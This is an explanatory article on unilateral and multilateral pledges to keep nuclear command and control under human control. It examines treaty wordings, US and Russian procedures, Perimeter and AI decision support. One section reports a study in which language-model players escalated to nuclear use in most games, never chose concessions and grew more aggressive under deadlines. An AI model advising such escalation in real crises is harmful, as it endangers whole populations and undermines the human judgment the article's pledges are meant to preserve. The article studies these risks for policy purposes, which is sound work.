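# Unilateral and multilateral commitments to keep nuclear command and control free of autonomous systems

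## Nuclear command and control, automation, and kinds of commitment

Nine states have nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, China, France, the United Kingdom, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. Several of their governments have said that people, not machines, will decide whether to use them, though no treaty requires this. Some made this statement individually, and the United States and China made it jointly in November 2024. In 2025 the United Nations General Assembly asked the same of every nuclear-armed state, although most of them opposed the request.

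At a minimum, these commitments rule out autonomous nuclear use, meaning the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon without a human decision to use it in that instance. They apply to nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the system of sensors, people, procedures and links a state uses to detect an attack, decide on nuclear use, and send or withhold the order. The US system has more than 250 components, and *The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026) traces how it grew piece by piece from the 1950s without an overall design.

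American officials run nuclear command and control on a rule they call "always/never". Crews must always be able to carry out a launch order from the president, and a weapon must never go off by accident or without the president's authority. These requirements are in tension, and automation can help meet one while undermining the other. For example, a relay that still works after a headquarters is destroyed could also pass on a false order.

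### From sensor to launch order

The American procedure is by far the best documented. In *All the King's Weapons*, Knight-Boyle (2025) reconstructs it from official handbooks and interviews with former officials, including a former head of US Strategic Command, the military command responsible for nuclear forces. Long before any alarm, planners choose targets under the president's written guidance and match weapons to them, and lawyers check the results against the law of armed conflict. An aide keeps the resulting short menu of strike options, the "Black Book", near the president at all times.

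Infrared satellites give the first warning of a missile launch, detecting the heat of a large rocket engine almost at once. Ground stations process the signal and send it to Strategic Command in Omaha, the joint US-Canadian warning command (NORAD) in Colorado Springs, and the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon. Radars in Greenland, Britain, Alaska, California and Massachusetts can detect a long-range missile roughly ten minutes after launch, depending on where it was launched.

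Teams at NORAD and Strategic Command then assess how likely the attack is to be real. They look for agreement between sensors that work on different physical principles, such as infrared satellites and radar, because a fault that causes an error in one kind should not affect the other. This practice is officially called "dual phenomenology" (Congressional Research Service, *Defense Primer*, 2026). The check takes time, and a president could decide to launch before the radar data arrive.

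Consultation works from the bottom up. Officers open an emergency conference call, bring in advisers, then the defense secretary and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and add the president if the threat still looks real. If their screens showed a massive surprise attack, they would probably go to the president immediately. Some advisers may be unreachable, and the president is free to ignore the others.

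The decision belongs to the president alone. Once the president wants to discuss strike options, the call becomes a formal "decision conference". The president can choose from the Black Book, ask planners to prepare a small new option, or wait. In a briefing on launch authority, the Congressional Research Service puts the flight time of a missile from Russia at around 30 minutes, and about half that for one from a submarine near the coast. Some analysts estimate that the time needed for the other steps leaves the president less than ten minutes to decide. That limit matters only if the president wants to launch before the attack lands. Submarines, and bombers that have already left their bases, might survive the attack and allow a later response.

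To authenticate the order, the president reads out a code from a card known as the "biscuit". This code confirms the president's identity but does not unlock any weapon. The Pentagon command center then turns the order into an encrypted message, reportedly about 150 characters long, containing the strike plan, the launch time and the unlocking codes. Launch crews open their safes and compare the message with their own sealed cards.

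Crews can carry out a launch order within minutes. A submarine launch reportedly takes four officers, and the missiles would be ready about 15 minutes after the order. On land, five crews of two officers each control a squadron of 50 missiles. Each crew turns its keys to "vote" for launch, and two votes are enough, so the missiles would launch even if six of the ten officers refused. A land-based launch could take as little as two minutes. If the ground centers were gone, crews aboard command aircraft could send the order or launch the land-based missiles themselves.

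The Pentagon's definition of NC3 covers ending nuclear operations, a step people forget, as well as starting them. But nobody can recall or disarm a ballistic missile in flight, so an order to terminate can only stop weapons that have not yet been launched.

Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, suspects that Russia has kept the basic design of the Soviet launch system, which was physically incapable of carrying out a launch order in peacetime. After an alarm, the top political and military leaders would confer and could send a "preliminary command", which switched on the links without ordering a launch. The General Staff would then normally wait for nuclear explosions on Soviet soil before the leaders gave the launch order. Since 2020, Russian doctrine has mentioned nuclear use on "reliable data" of an incoming missile attack, which would mean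 acting on warning alone. Podvig thinks this may be a way to keep an attacker guessing, and not necessarily the preferred plan.

### Automation, old and new

Both ends of this sequence have long relied on machines. In the 1950s the American Semi-Automatic Ground Environment system used one of the first computer networks to connect early warning with the centers that directed fighters and anti-aircraft missiles. Today, satellites transmit their detections instantly, and launch computers aim the missiles after a crew enters the number of a strike plan. Soviet warning computers graded their alarms ("a single target", "a group of targets", "a massive launch"), and Podvig considers it possible that the most serious alarms went straight to the General Staff before people evaluated them. People still carry out the middle of the sequence, from consultation to authentication.

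The older software follows instructions that engineers wrote in advance. A machine-learning system, which is what most people now mean by AI, gets its behavior from training on examples, and nobody can check it by reading its rules. Training one for missile warning is harder still because developers have plenty of data on test launches but none on a real nuclear attack.

AI is entering nuclear command and control mainly in warning and assessment. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes two American projects. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit plans technology that would combine satellite, radar and other intelligence data and find connections analysts might miss. In 2024, the defense contractor Northrop Grumman was developing software to filter out false missile tracks based on an object's speed, shape and altitude. Other uses are still proposals, such as comparing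 the infrared signature of a suspected launch with known ones, or detecting faulty sensors. Agahi cautions that software may be good at establishing that something has been launched, but judging whether it is a threat requires an understanding of politics and military context that the software may lack.

How far this has gone is harder to determine. The Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026), a speech by its director Daryl Kimball, quotes the head of Strategic Command, who said in March 2026 that AI and machine learning "are now integral to USSTRATCOM's mission" for analyzing "vast data streams". Three months later, Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, judged that AI in nuclear operations was "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon, though they saw some progress in areas such as the cybersecurity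 of NC3. These statements can both be true, because the commander's quoted words concern data analysis, not the launch order, and Scharre and Depp were comparing nuclear work with the department's much bigger push to use AI in planning, intelligence and office functions.

Two developments could bring AI nearer to the decision itself. One is decision support, meaning software that gathers, filters or ranks information or options for a person who then decides. The Biden administration's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review listed "advanced decision support technology" among possible improvements to NC3, and General Anthony Cotton, who then led Strategic Command, said it would use AI "to enable and accelerate human decision-making". The other is the Pentagon's project to connect the command networks of all the armed services. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to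 Mitigate Military AI Risks*, point out that AI is central to how this network is meant to interpret incoming information, and that integrating NC3 is one of the project's five lines of effort. If NC3 is integrated, AI-processed material from a conventional war could reach a nuclear conference call without anyone having decided to put AI into nuclear command.

Some nuclear uses of AI do not involve launch decisions. TechRadar's *Why the US Air Force wants AI* reports that maintenance data for the aging Minuteman III missiles is spread across some 60 disconnected systems, and that the Air Force wants a single AI interface to it. A commitment that banned "AI in nuclear weapons systems" outright would also prohibit this interface, probably without benefiting anyone. Nearly all of this evidence is American, so it is a poor guide to what Russia or China is doing.

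### Perimeter and the 1983 false alarm

As far as the public record shows, the Soviet Union came closer than any other state to an automated launch system. Its procedure was to wait for explosions before ordering a launch, but the first explosions might kill the people who were supposed to give the order. Perimeter was one of the measures meant to address this problem.

The best-established part of Perimeter is a set of command missiles. Once a person had given the launch order, these missiles would relay it directly to individual silos, bypassing every level of command in between. The United States developed a missile-borne transmitter for the same purpose in 1961.

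According to Podvig, the preliminary command would authorize at least one reserve command post to order a launch on its own, provided that nuclear explosions had been confirmed and that both the leadership and the General Staff's central post were lost. The reserve post therefore had no authority to launch unless the leaders had given that command beforehand. No outsider knows how much freedom the post's officers then had.

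In the legend of the "Dead Hand", the launch order goes out automatically once the conditions are met, perhaps with no person involved. Podvig finds that the legend is based on a real idea. Soviet documents show that officials in the 1980s discussed an automatic mode that would be switched on in a period of threat. The adversary would be notified, so that a strike on the leadership would look pointless. The documents also show that the idea lacked support among top leaders and that the system never ran this way.

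Popular accounts have been less careful with the distinction. Blair (1993), an American analyst of nuclear command, warned that "a doomsday system might be set in motion by mistake", and cited the danger in arguing for taking missiles off hair-trigger alert. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *The Whole Point of the Doomsday Machine is Lost* (2009) repeated a *Wired* magazine story that the system was still in operation. West Hawaii Today (2012), in an account of Colonel Valery Yarynich, who had worked on Perimeter, used the phrase "partially automatic", which fits Podvig's version better than the legend does. The two accounts are not independent, because Podvig relies heavily on a book by Yarynich. Podvig also warns that the Soviet record is fragmentary. Most likely, Soviet leaders arranged to delegate the decision to officers in a bunker, and considered delegating it to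 a machine but did not do so. Whether anything like Perimeter runs today, and in what mode, is an open question.

The best-known false alarm in the Soviet warning system happened in the same period. On the night of September 26, 1983, the satellite part of the system signaled that several missiles had left the United States. The duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, checked for visual confirmation, concluded that the alarm was false and reported this to the higher command center. Such a mistake was more dangerous that year because of Soviet fears of an attack. Documents published by the National Security Archive (2018) show that senior figures in Soviet intelligence, the military and the Politburo feared, to varying degrees, a Western first strike.

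The procedure that Podvig describes suggests that Petrov's role in preventing a nuclear war is probably overstated. Had he passed the alarm on as real, the General Staff would still have had to validate it, and the leaders would have had to confer and send the preliminary command. They would then normally have waited for explosions, and there would have been none. But Petrov did keep a false report from reaching frightened people who had little time. He was assessing a warning, several steps before any launch order, and AI is now being introduced at that stage. A government could replace an officer in Petrov's position with software and still say truthfully that a human decides on launch.

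People in the sequence also make mistakes. In 2018 an employee of Hawaii's emergency agency pressed the wrong button and sent the public a warning of an incoming missile. A text message correcting it went out 38 minutes later.

### Parties, legal force and conditions

The number of states that make a commitment does not determine whether it binds them under international law. Nuclear history has examples of both binding and voluntary commitments, made unilaterally and multilaterally.

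| | No legal duty | Duty under international law |
|---|---|---|
| **One state** | US statement on a human "in the loop", 2022 | France's statements ending atmospheric nuclear tests, 1974 |
| **Two or more states** | US-China statement on human control, 2024 | New START, the US-Russian treaty limiting strategic weapons, 2011–2026 |

In the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Biden administration committed to keeping a human in the loop, meaning that certain actions cannot go ahead until a person approves them. This commitment is a policy, so the next administration can change it in a new review without giving any other state a legal complaint.

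A state can make a legally binding commitment on its own, as France did in 1974. Australia and New Zealand had taken France to the International Court of Justice over its nuclear tests in the Pacific, and during 1974 the French president and ministers said publicly that atmospheric testing would stop after that year's series. In December the court held that these statements legally bound France, even though no other state had accepted them or given anything in return. They were binding because French officials had made them publicly and, in the court's reading, with the intention of binding France. Most official statements do not meet this test, and governments that want to avoid being bound can word theirs accordingly.

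A commitment can also be written into national law. The US Congress included a policy statement in its defense authorization act for 2025 that AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards". The statement carries more weight domestically than a speech, but a later Congress can drop it, and it gives no rights to Russia or China.

A political commitment does not become legally binding when more states join it. In 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should stay in control of any decision to use nuclear weapons, but theirs was a political declaration, which creates expectations but no legal obligation. General Assembly resolutions on disarmament are recommendations, however large the majority. In the United States, the Senate considers treaties before ratification, while the Congressional Research Service notes that political commitments may need no Senate action.

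New START was legally binding on its two parties, but Russia announced in 2023 that it was suspending its participation, the United States called the suspension invalid, and the treaty expired in February 2026. A legally binding agreement can end sooner than an informal practice.

A commitment may also be conditional, whether or not it is legally binding and however many states make it. A conditional pledge holds only while other states meet its conditions. For example, the United States has long promised not to use nuclear weapons against non-nuclear states that belong to the Non-Proliferation Treaty and meet their obligations under it. The 2022 American statement on human control is unconditional, so it would still apply if Russia automated its nuclear command and control. Treaties are usually conditional, since a serious breach by one side can release the other, and most nuclear treaties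 let a party withdraw if it decides that its supreme interests are at stake.

Reciprocal unilateral measures fall between a lone pledge and an agreement. In autumn 1991, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw most of its short-range nuclear weapons from deployment, and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev responded within days with similar steps. Each leader expected the other to follow, although they had not signed an agreement.

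All the commitments on human control made so far belong in the left-hand column. As of May 2026, Cortino and Murphy found no legal framework that binds nuclear-armed states to keep a human in the loop. To bind themselves, governments would need a treaty or a declaration as deliberate as France's, and either would have to specify what they were promising. The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) describes human authority over launch as "a broad political principle" that has yet to become operational safeguards.

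## What "human control" over nuclear weapons requires and forbids

Governments mean different things when they promise human control over nuclear weapons. Some wordings cover both the information that reaches a leader and the leader's decision. Others cover only the decision, which leaves out warning and analysis, where most of the AI is being introduced.

### Five wordings

In the U.S. Department of Defense's *2022 Nuclear Posture Review*, the Biden administration committed to keeping a human "in the loop" for "all actions critical to informing and executing" the president's decisions to start or end nuclear use. This commitment ends a paragraph on accidental and unauthorized launch, after assurances that the United States has redundant sensors and that the president would probably have time to deliberate.

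The British-French formula is two months older. According to the Arms Control Association's fact sheet *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, Britain, France and the United States put it in a joint paper for a Non-Proliferation Treaty conference in August 2022. They promised "human control and involvement" in "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" on nuclear use. "Sovereign decisions" leaves open who decides, whereas the American review names the president. In September 2024, a summit on military AI in Seoul repeated the formula almost word for word in its Blueprint for Action (REAIM, *Responsible AI in the Military Domain*).

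China attended the Seoul summit but did not sign the Blueprint, according to AFP's *Humans not AI should control nuclear weapons* (2024). Two months later, Presidents Xi and Biden affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Their wording does not mention informing or executing that decision. However, the Blueprint deals with military AI in general, so China may have had reasons for not signing it that were unrelated to those two words.

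The fifth text is the UN General Assembly's resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025). In paragraph 1 the Assembly demands "human control and oversight" over nuclear command, control and communications systems, whether or not they contain AI. In paragraph 2 it urges "nuclear-weapon States" to adopt and publish policies affirming that systems containing AI will stay under human control and "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons". In the Non-Proliferation Treaty, "nuclear-weapon States" means only the five recognized ones.

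| | Warning and assessment | Preparing strike options | Decision to use | Sending and carrying out the order | Ending nuclear use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **US review, 2022** | Critical actions | Critical actions | Assumes the president decides | Critical actions | Critical actions |
| **British-French formula, 2022, and Seoul Blueprint, 2024** | Critical actions | Critical actions | Implied | Critical actions | Not mentioned |
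| **US-China affirmation, 2024** | Not covered | Not covered | Covered | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| **UN resolution, paragraph 1** | Covered | Covered, if planning counts as part of the system | Implied | Covered | Covered |
| **UN resolution, paragraph 2** | Systems with AI | Systems with AI, if planning counts | No autonomous initiation | Systems with AI | Systems with AI |

Much of the table depends on what "critical" means. In *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, Su, Wan and colleagues (2025), of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, find that states have not fully specified which actions the word covers. Each government can therefore decide for itself which actions are critical, without disclosing its decision. It could treat the final warning assessment as critical and the software that sorts raw sensor data as routine,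 even though the assessment depends on the sorting.

Paragraph 1 of the UN resolution avoids this problem by covering the whole system, but states do not agree on what the system includes. Su and colleagues write that the American definition includes situational awareness, planning and decision making, while in China the term refers mainly to the software of technical command systems. The same demand could therefore cover less in China than in the United States. The difficulty in paragraph 2 is the verb "initiate". Software that detected a launch and automatically opened an emergency conference call might be said to initiate a decision, while software that fired the missiles after a human order would not.

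American wordings also differ from one another. In its 2025 defense authorization act, Congress endorsed "positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President", which covers carrying out the order but not the information behind it. According to the Arms Control Association, the Trump administration promised in May 2026 to keep a human in the loop "for informing and executing" the president's decisions. That wording covers the information again but drops the phrase "all actions critical to", so it is less clear how much of the work a person has to approve.

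A White House rule quoted in *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) bars agencies from using AI "intended to" remove the human from these critical actions. Intent is a weak test. An agency might introduce software to help its analysts and find years later that they approve whatever the software produces. The agency would not have broken the rule, because nobody intended that result.

### What is different about nuclear weapons

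The phrase "in the loop" comes from debates about conventional weapons. Under a 2012 Pentagon definition, a human is in the loop if the weapon needs an operator to select and authorize specific targets, and "on the loop" if the operator can only step in to stop it. These definitions work for a drone crew, but when a computer interprets an infrared signal, there is no target to authorize. Someone has to decide what the person must approve, which could be every sensor report, the combined assessment, or only the message to the president.

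Switzerland raised this problem when it explained its vote for the UN resolution, according to the transcript of the United Nations' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025). It objected that the text does not address what is specific about ensuring human control over nuclear weapons and is too vague about the follow-up work. The Swiss delegate also thought that one paragraph of the preamble mixes up general digital risks, such as intrusion, with those specific to AI, and that the text could have said more about how AI might reduce the risk of nuclear war.

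The tests that diplomats have developed for human control of conventional weapons do not transfer well to nuclear weapons. A 2024 UN report on autonomous weapons, summarized by Su and colleagues, lists abilities that human operators should have, including limiting where and for how long a weapon operates, changing its mission, and interrupting or deactivating it. Ballistic missiles cannot be recalled, so they fail the last test even when no AI is involved. Humans therefore have to exercise control almost entirely before launch, when the leader depends on sensors and analysts for nearly everything. A rule that covers only the leader's decision applies to the step that governments were least likely to automate anyway.

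Some governments would rather not define these terms. Russia calls human control an important constraint on military AI, but it opposes writing phrases such as "meaningful human control" into international agreements, arguing that international law does not clearly define them.

Other critics object to the principle itself. The United States included the British-French formula in its draft of a political declaration on military AI in February 2023 and removed it by November. Lawfare's *Too Much Too Soon* quotes the official explanation that the subject "requires much more discussion". Su and colleagues report that officials from non-nuclear states said in private that promising human decision-making might seem to legitimize nuclear use as long as a human orders it. Their concern has some basis, because none of the five wordings forbids a leader to start a nuclear war, whether the leader's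 information is good or bad.

### Software that informs the decision

Suppose software estimates how likely each missile track is to be real, and an officer reads the estimate and decides what to report. All five wordings allow this, since a person still makes the assessment. If the software replaced the officer, the US-China affirmation would still allow it, but the 2022 wordings would not if the government counts warning assessment as critical.

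Filtering is a harder case. If software discards a track as false before any officer sees it, nobody has approved the discard, and the officer has no way of knowing there was anything to approve. On a strict reading of "informing", people would have to be able to see what the software discarded. But checking the discarded tracks would use up some of the time the filter was supposed to save.

Approval also means little if the officer cannot judge what the software is doing. Article 36 (2016), a British organization that campaigns on weapons, proposed four elements of human control:

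- technology that is predictable, reliable and transparent;
- accurate information for the user about the outcome sought, the technology and the context;
- timely human judgment and action, with a chance to intervene;
- accountability to a certain standard.

An officer who approves every message is in the loop by the Pentagon's definition, even without being able to tell why the software rated a track as real. That officer still lacks most of the second element. Lu Chuanying, a Chinese specialist whom Su and colleagues cite, expects such opacity to make people doubt the system during an emergency. An opaque system could therefore do harm if people believe its errors or ignore its correct outputs.

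AI that ranks strike options comes closer to the decision. The president already chooses from prepared options in the Black Book, but human planners can explain their choices. Software that put together new options during an attack would leave little time for explanation or legal review. The US-China affirmation would still permit such software as long as the president made the choice, and the 2022 wordings would probably permit it if an officer approved the list first.

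*Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) argues that labels like "human-in-the-loop" leave a gap, because an advisory system can shape a lethal decision without carrying it out. The paper proposes requiring extra oversight for any system that relies on machine learning to help decide or advise on lethal force, if that machine learning poses risks peculiar to AI. The requirement would apply whether or not a human supervises. Software that ranks nuclear options would clearly qualify. The proposal covers military AI in general and does not specify what the oversight would look like inside a classified nuclear command.

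A person who must approve a launch within a few seconds is formally in the loop, because nothing happens without approval. But by Article 36's third element the person has no control, because there is no time for judgment. In the Iraq war that began in 2003, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three people. The International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), in its *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems*, blames the demand for a fast veto. The Patriot crews could only veto an attack, whereas a nuclear crew would have to approve one. Requiring approval is safer, because doing nothing stops the launch, but the crew would still have too little time to judge.

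Very short deadlines can arise without AI. During the fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025, India fired BrahMos cruise missiles at an air base near Pakistan's nuclear command centers. An adviser to Pakistan's prime minister later said that Pakistan had 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether an incoming missile carried a nuclear warhead. Su and colleagues see this as an incentive for Pakistan to speed up its response with AI. None of the five wordings sets a minimum time for deliberation. The American review comes nearest, because it links the human in the loop to a posture that does not rely on launching under attack. A government might do more for human control by giving up the option of launching on warning than by restricting software.

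### Experiments on machine advice

All the cases so far depend on whether people think for themselves when a machine advises them. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) tested this in *What is Human in Judgment?* with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public from nine countries, all aged 25 or under and with some university education. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. They then received advice attributed to either an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. Half of the kinds of advice they could receive were wrong.

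The analysis focused on the easier rounds, in which participants could check the AI's advice against the picture. Cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of these trials, and the public did so in 9.0%. Those percentages include trials in which the AI was right. For trials with wrong AI advice, Kahn and colleagues estimated that cadets followed it 8.3% of the time and the public 18.2%, after adjusting for differences between the groups. Training may explain the gap, but the study's design cannot prove it.

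Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, and they conclude that distrust was far more common than excessive trust. The 45% figure is doubtful. Each cadet had five easy rounds, and AI advice appeared in about 44% of rounds, which gives about 519 easy rounds with advice, close to the paper's total of 516. That total therefore seems to include trials in which the cadet's first answer already matched the advice. If so, cadets who agreed with the AI from the start were counted as rejecting its advice because they did not switch.

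Cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of trials when the researchers told them the adviser, human or AI, had been extensively tested, and in 4.6% when told it was still in testing. This is sensible, but it matters for nuclear warning because any system that reached an operations center would come with assurances of extensive testing.

The experiment probably understates how far officers would come to rely on a warning system. Its participants saw wrong advice repeatedly within a few minutes, whereas a warning officer might work for years with software that is almost always right. Kahn and colleagues cite an earlier review which found that people make more errors of this kind when automation is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. The experiment also could not measure errors of omission, in which people fail to act because the machine raised no alarm, and a filter for false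 tracks would make those errors more likely. However, warning officers work in teams, have far more training than a 22-year-old cadet, and can compare readings from different kinds of sensor.

Other research examines what the advice itself might be like. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three language models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) play the leaders of two fictional nuclear-armed superpowers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. Both sides chose at the same time from 30 actions ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. To simulate accidents, the program occasionally replaced a choice with a more escalatory one.

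At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games, and 76% reached threats of strategic nuclear attack. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. The mildest option they chose was returning to the starting position, in 6.9% of cases. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and the accident rule produced it twice after GPT-5.2 had chosen a less extreme action.

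GPT-5.2 behaved very differently in games with a deadline. Without one, it crossed the threshold of tactical nuclear use in 17% of games and lost every game. When the scenario had a final turn after which defeat was permanent, it crossed the threshold in every game and won 75% of them. A developer who had tested GPT-5.2 only in open-ended crises would have thought it cautious. Payne points out that the deadlines were part of particular scenarios, so other features may account for some of the change. The deadlines also limited the number of turns, not the time the model had to think, so they did not reproduce the few minutes a president would have to decide.

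The 95% comes from a game with winners and losers in which the models played leaders, some of them under instructions that the opportunity might not come again, so it should not be read as a forecast. The models were not advising a person who could ask questions or refuse. Payne did not run the same game with human players, so the study cannot show how much of the escalation came from the models and how much from the rules. He cites an earlier comparison in which language models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated US-China crisis. All three models in his study have since had successors. Payne remarks that nobody proposes to let language models make nuclear decisions, and there is no public evidence that any nuclear command uses one to rank strike options. Still, the results give governments reason to test any language model adviser under many kinds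 of pressure before showing its output to a leader.

### Machines that carry out or block an order

A leader could also decide in advance and leave the launch to a machine, as in the automatic mode that Soviet officials discussed for Perimeter but never used. A government running such a system could claim to respect the US-China affirmation, because a human had decided to use nuclear weapons under certain conditions and the affirmation does not explicitly require a human decision in each instance.

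The wordings that mention execution are much stronger here. If a person must approve every critical action in carrying out the order, a machine cannot check the conditions and then launch. The requirement of "positive human actions" that Congress endorsed has the same effect. Paragraph 2 of the UN resolution is less certain to rule this out, since a government could argue that its leader, not the machine, initiated the decision. Podvig thinks the Soviet Union actually delegated authority to officers in a bunker. That arrangement is compatible with all of these texts, because officers are human and human control does not mean control by the head of state unless a text names one, as the American review does.

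Poseidon is a Russian nuclear-powered underwater vehicle designed to carry a nuclear weapon without a crew. In November 2025 the American delegate told the First Committee that Russia had tested it while the committee was in session. If a commander orders a Poseidon to attack a particular port, the nuclear use is not autonomous, because a human has decided on it and the vehicle then finds its own way, much as a missile does. The use would be autonomous if Russia sent an armed Poseidon on patrol with instructions to attack whenever certain conditions arose. An observer who saw only the vehicle could not tell which mission it was on.

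Even the first mission differs from a missile launch, because an underwater vehicle would take far longer to cross an ocean and a war could end in the meantime. A government that promised human control over ending nuclear use, as the United States did in its 2022 review, would need a reliable way to recall the vehicle, but communicating with anything deep underwater is difficult. Russia has made no such promise in any of the five texts. The UN resolution applies to command, control and communications systems, and it is unclear whether these include the vehicle's own guidance.

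Su and colleagues suggest an international ban on autonomous nuclear weapon systems. They report that none is generally believed to be in operation yet, which should make a ban easier to accept. The ban might have to cover every uncrewed platform that can carry either conventional or nuclear weapons, because otherwise a state could call its system conventional. That would make the ban much wider and affect drones that militaries want for other purposes. A narrower bill, introduced in the US Congress in 2023, would have denied federal money for using an autonomous weapons system to launch a nuclear weapon.

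The last case is a machine that can stop a launch but not start one. Simple versions have existed for decades, such as permissive action links, which prevent anyone from arming or launching a weapon without the right code. These devices don't assess whether an order is wise. An AI veto would, for instance by blocking an order when it rated the warning data as false. Su and colleagues propose a milder measure, a shutdown mechanism that would serve as a fail-safe against unintended or escalatory use of force. It is modeled on the one that AI companies promised in 2024 for dangerous models.

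An AI veto would probably violate the 2022 wordings, because a machine could block the execution of a president's decision with no human involved. Letting a commander override the veto would fix that, but the veto would then be only a warning. The US-China affirmation is ambiguous about a veto, since a leader whose order can be blocked does not fully control the decision. Paragraph 2 of the UN resolution would permit the veto, because blocking a launch does not initiate one.

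If human control is meant to prevent accidental nuclear war, there is a good case for allowing more automation in systems that can block a launch than in systems that can start one. Military commanders have a serious reason to resist an automated veto. The "always/never" rule requires that a valid order always work, and an enemy who learned to trigger the veto could disarm a country without attacking it.

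## Pledges that states have made on their own

States have pledged human control in documents of very different standing. The United States first made the promise in a paper for a treaty conference, and its "in the loop" wording comes from a Pentagon policy review. Britain's promise first appeared as a line in its defense ministry's AI strategy. A president can abandon a policy statement in a day, without the legislative votes needed to repeal a statute.

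### Who can undo a pledge

| Form | Example | Who can undo it | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Doctrine** | US Nuclear Posture Review, 2022 | The president | At once |
| **Presidential memorandum** | US rules on AI in national security, 2024 | The president | At once |
| **Ministry strategy or official statement** | British Defence AI Strategy, 2022 | The government of the day | At once, often by publishing a newer text |
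| **Conference paper or national report** | British-French-American working paper, 2022 | Each government for itself | At once, with no procedure for withdrawing |
| **Statute** | US defense authorization act for 2025 | Congress and the president, or two-thirds of both houses without the president | Usually months |

American doctrine has tended to last as long as the administration that wrote it. Every new administration from Bill Clinton's to Joe Biden's published its own posture review, according to the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank. Chapter 24 of the US Code's title on the armed forces requires the defense secretary to brief the defense committees in Congress by March 15 each year on the strategy, plans and options for using nuclear weapons. The briefing gives Congress a chance to object but no power to block anything.

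A working paper is even less binding. Governments submit one to a conference to set out their views, and the conference does not vote on it. If France withdrew its support for the 2022 paper, it would not have to notify anyone, and Britain and the United States would have no legal grounds to object. In Britain, ministers can replace a defense strategy without a vote in Parliament. A pledge in any of these forms can also lapse without an announcement. A government may publish a new text that omits the pledge, leaving outsiders to guess whether it meant to signal a change in policy.

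A statute is harder to undo, but its effect depends on what it requires. If Congress forbids spending on something, officials who spend the money anyway break the law, but an official who ignores a policy that Congress has only declared probably does not.

### The American pledge since January 2025

The "in the loop" pledge has outlived the administration that made it. As of March 2026, nobody had withdrawn the 2022 review that contains it, and Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, told senators that month that he did not plan a formal new posture review. But he thought the first Trump administration's declaratory policy, meaning its public position on when it might use nuclear weapons, "was very good", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *US Won’t Update Nuclear Posture Review*. That policy dates from 2018, four years before the "in the loop" pledge.

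In spring 2026 the Trump administration told the Non-Proliferation Treaty's review conference that it had just released a national report. In that report, as the Arms Control Association quotes it, the administration promised to keep a human in the loop "in all cases" for informing and executing the president's decisions. This is good evidence of continuity, because President Trump had no obligation to repeat Biden's promise and has discarded much of Biden's AI policy.

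Some of what he discarded had put the promise into practice. In October 2024 Biden's staff issued the Executive Office of the President's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024), which contained the White House rule barring agencies from using AI with the intent of removing the human from these critical actions. The rule was on a short list of prohibited uses. Agency officials could waive the framework's safety procedures for other risky uses of AI for up to a year at a time, but the waiver clause did not cover the prohibited uses.

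On June 5, 2026, Trump rescinded a Biden memorandum and its "associated guidance" in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). Biden's staff had written this framework to carry out one section of that memorandum, so the rescission almost certainly ended the rule on nuclear decisions, after about 19 months. The public text of the new memorandum does not mention nuclear weapons.

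Trump's memorandum ordered three replacements within 90 days: a revised Pentagon directive on autonomous weapons, a policy on AI in national security systems, and a classified annex. Any of them could restore the rule, and the annex could do so without the public or a rival government learning of it. The memorandum also directs the Pentagon to adopt AI that respects the "chain of command", which it defines as a succession of individuals. A lawyer could argue that this definition allows only a person to give a launch order, although the drafters do not seem to have had nuclear weapons in mind.

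Within a few months, the administration repeated the pledge to other countries and removed the rule that had applied it to American agencies. It probably removed the rule as part of a broader rollback of Biden's AI policy, without anyone intending to automate a launch. But the episode shows that a foreign government can learn little from the pledge alone, since a Russian or Chinese analyst who read only the national report would have missed the change.

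The Arms Control Association (2026) reported in August that the Pentagon was planning new guidance on nuclear use, with more emphasis on tactical weapons and limited strikes. Planners would then have to prepare more options, and they might want AI to help. Such guidance is largely secret, so an administration could strengthen or weaken the human role in it without changing its public pledge.

### What Congress has enacted and proposed

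The U.S. Congress has legislated on the question once, in *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, part of the annual National Defense Authorization Act that became law in December 2024. The section opens with a "sense of Congress", an opinion without legal force, that is favorable to AI. It describes opportunities to use AI to protect early warning networks and improve planning, and calls for "particular care" that AI does not make critical strategic assets easier to compromise.

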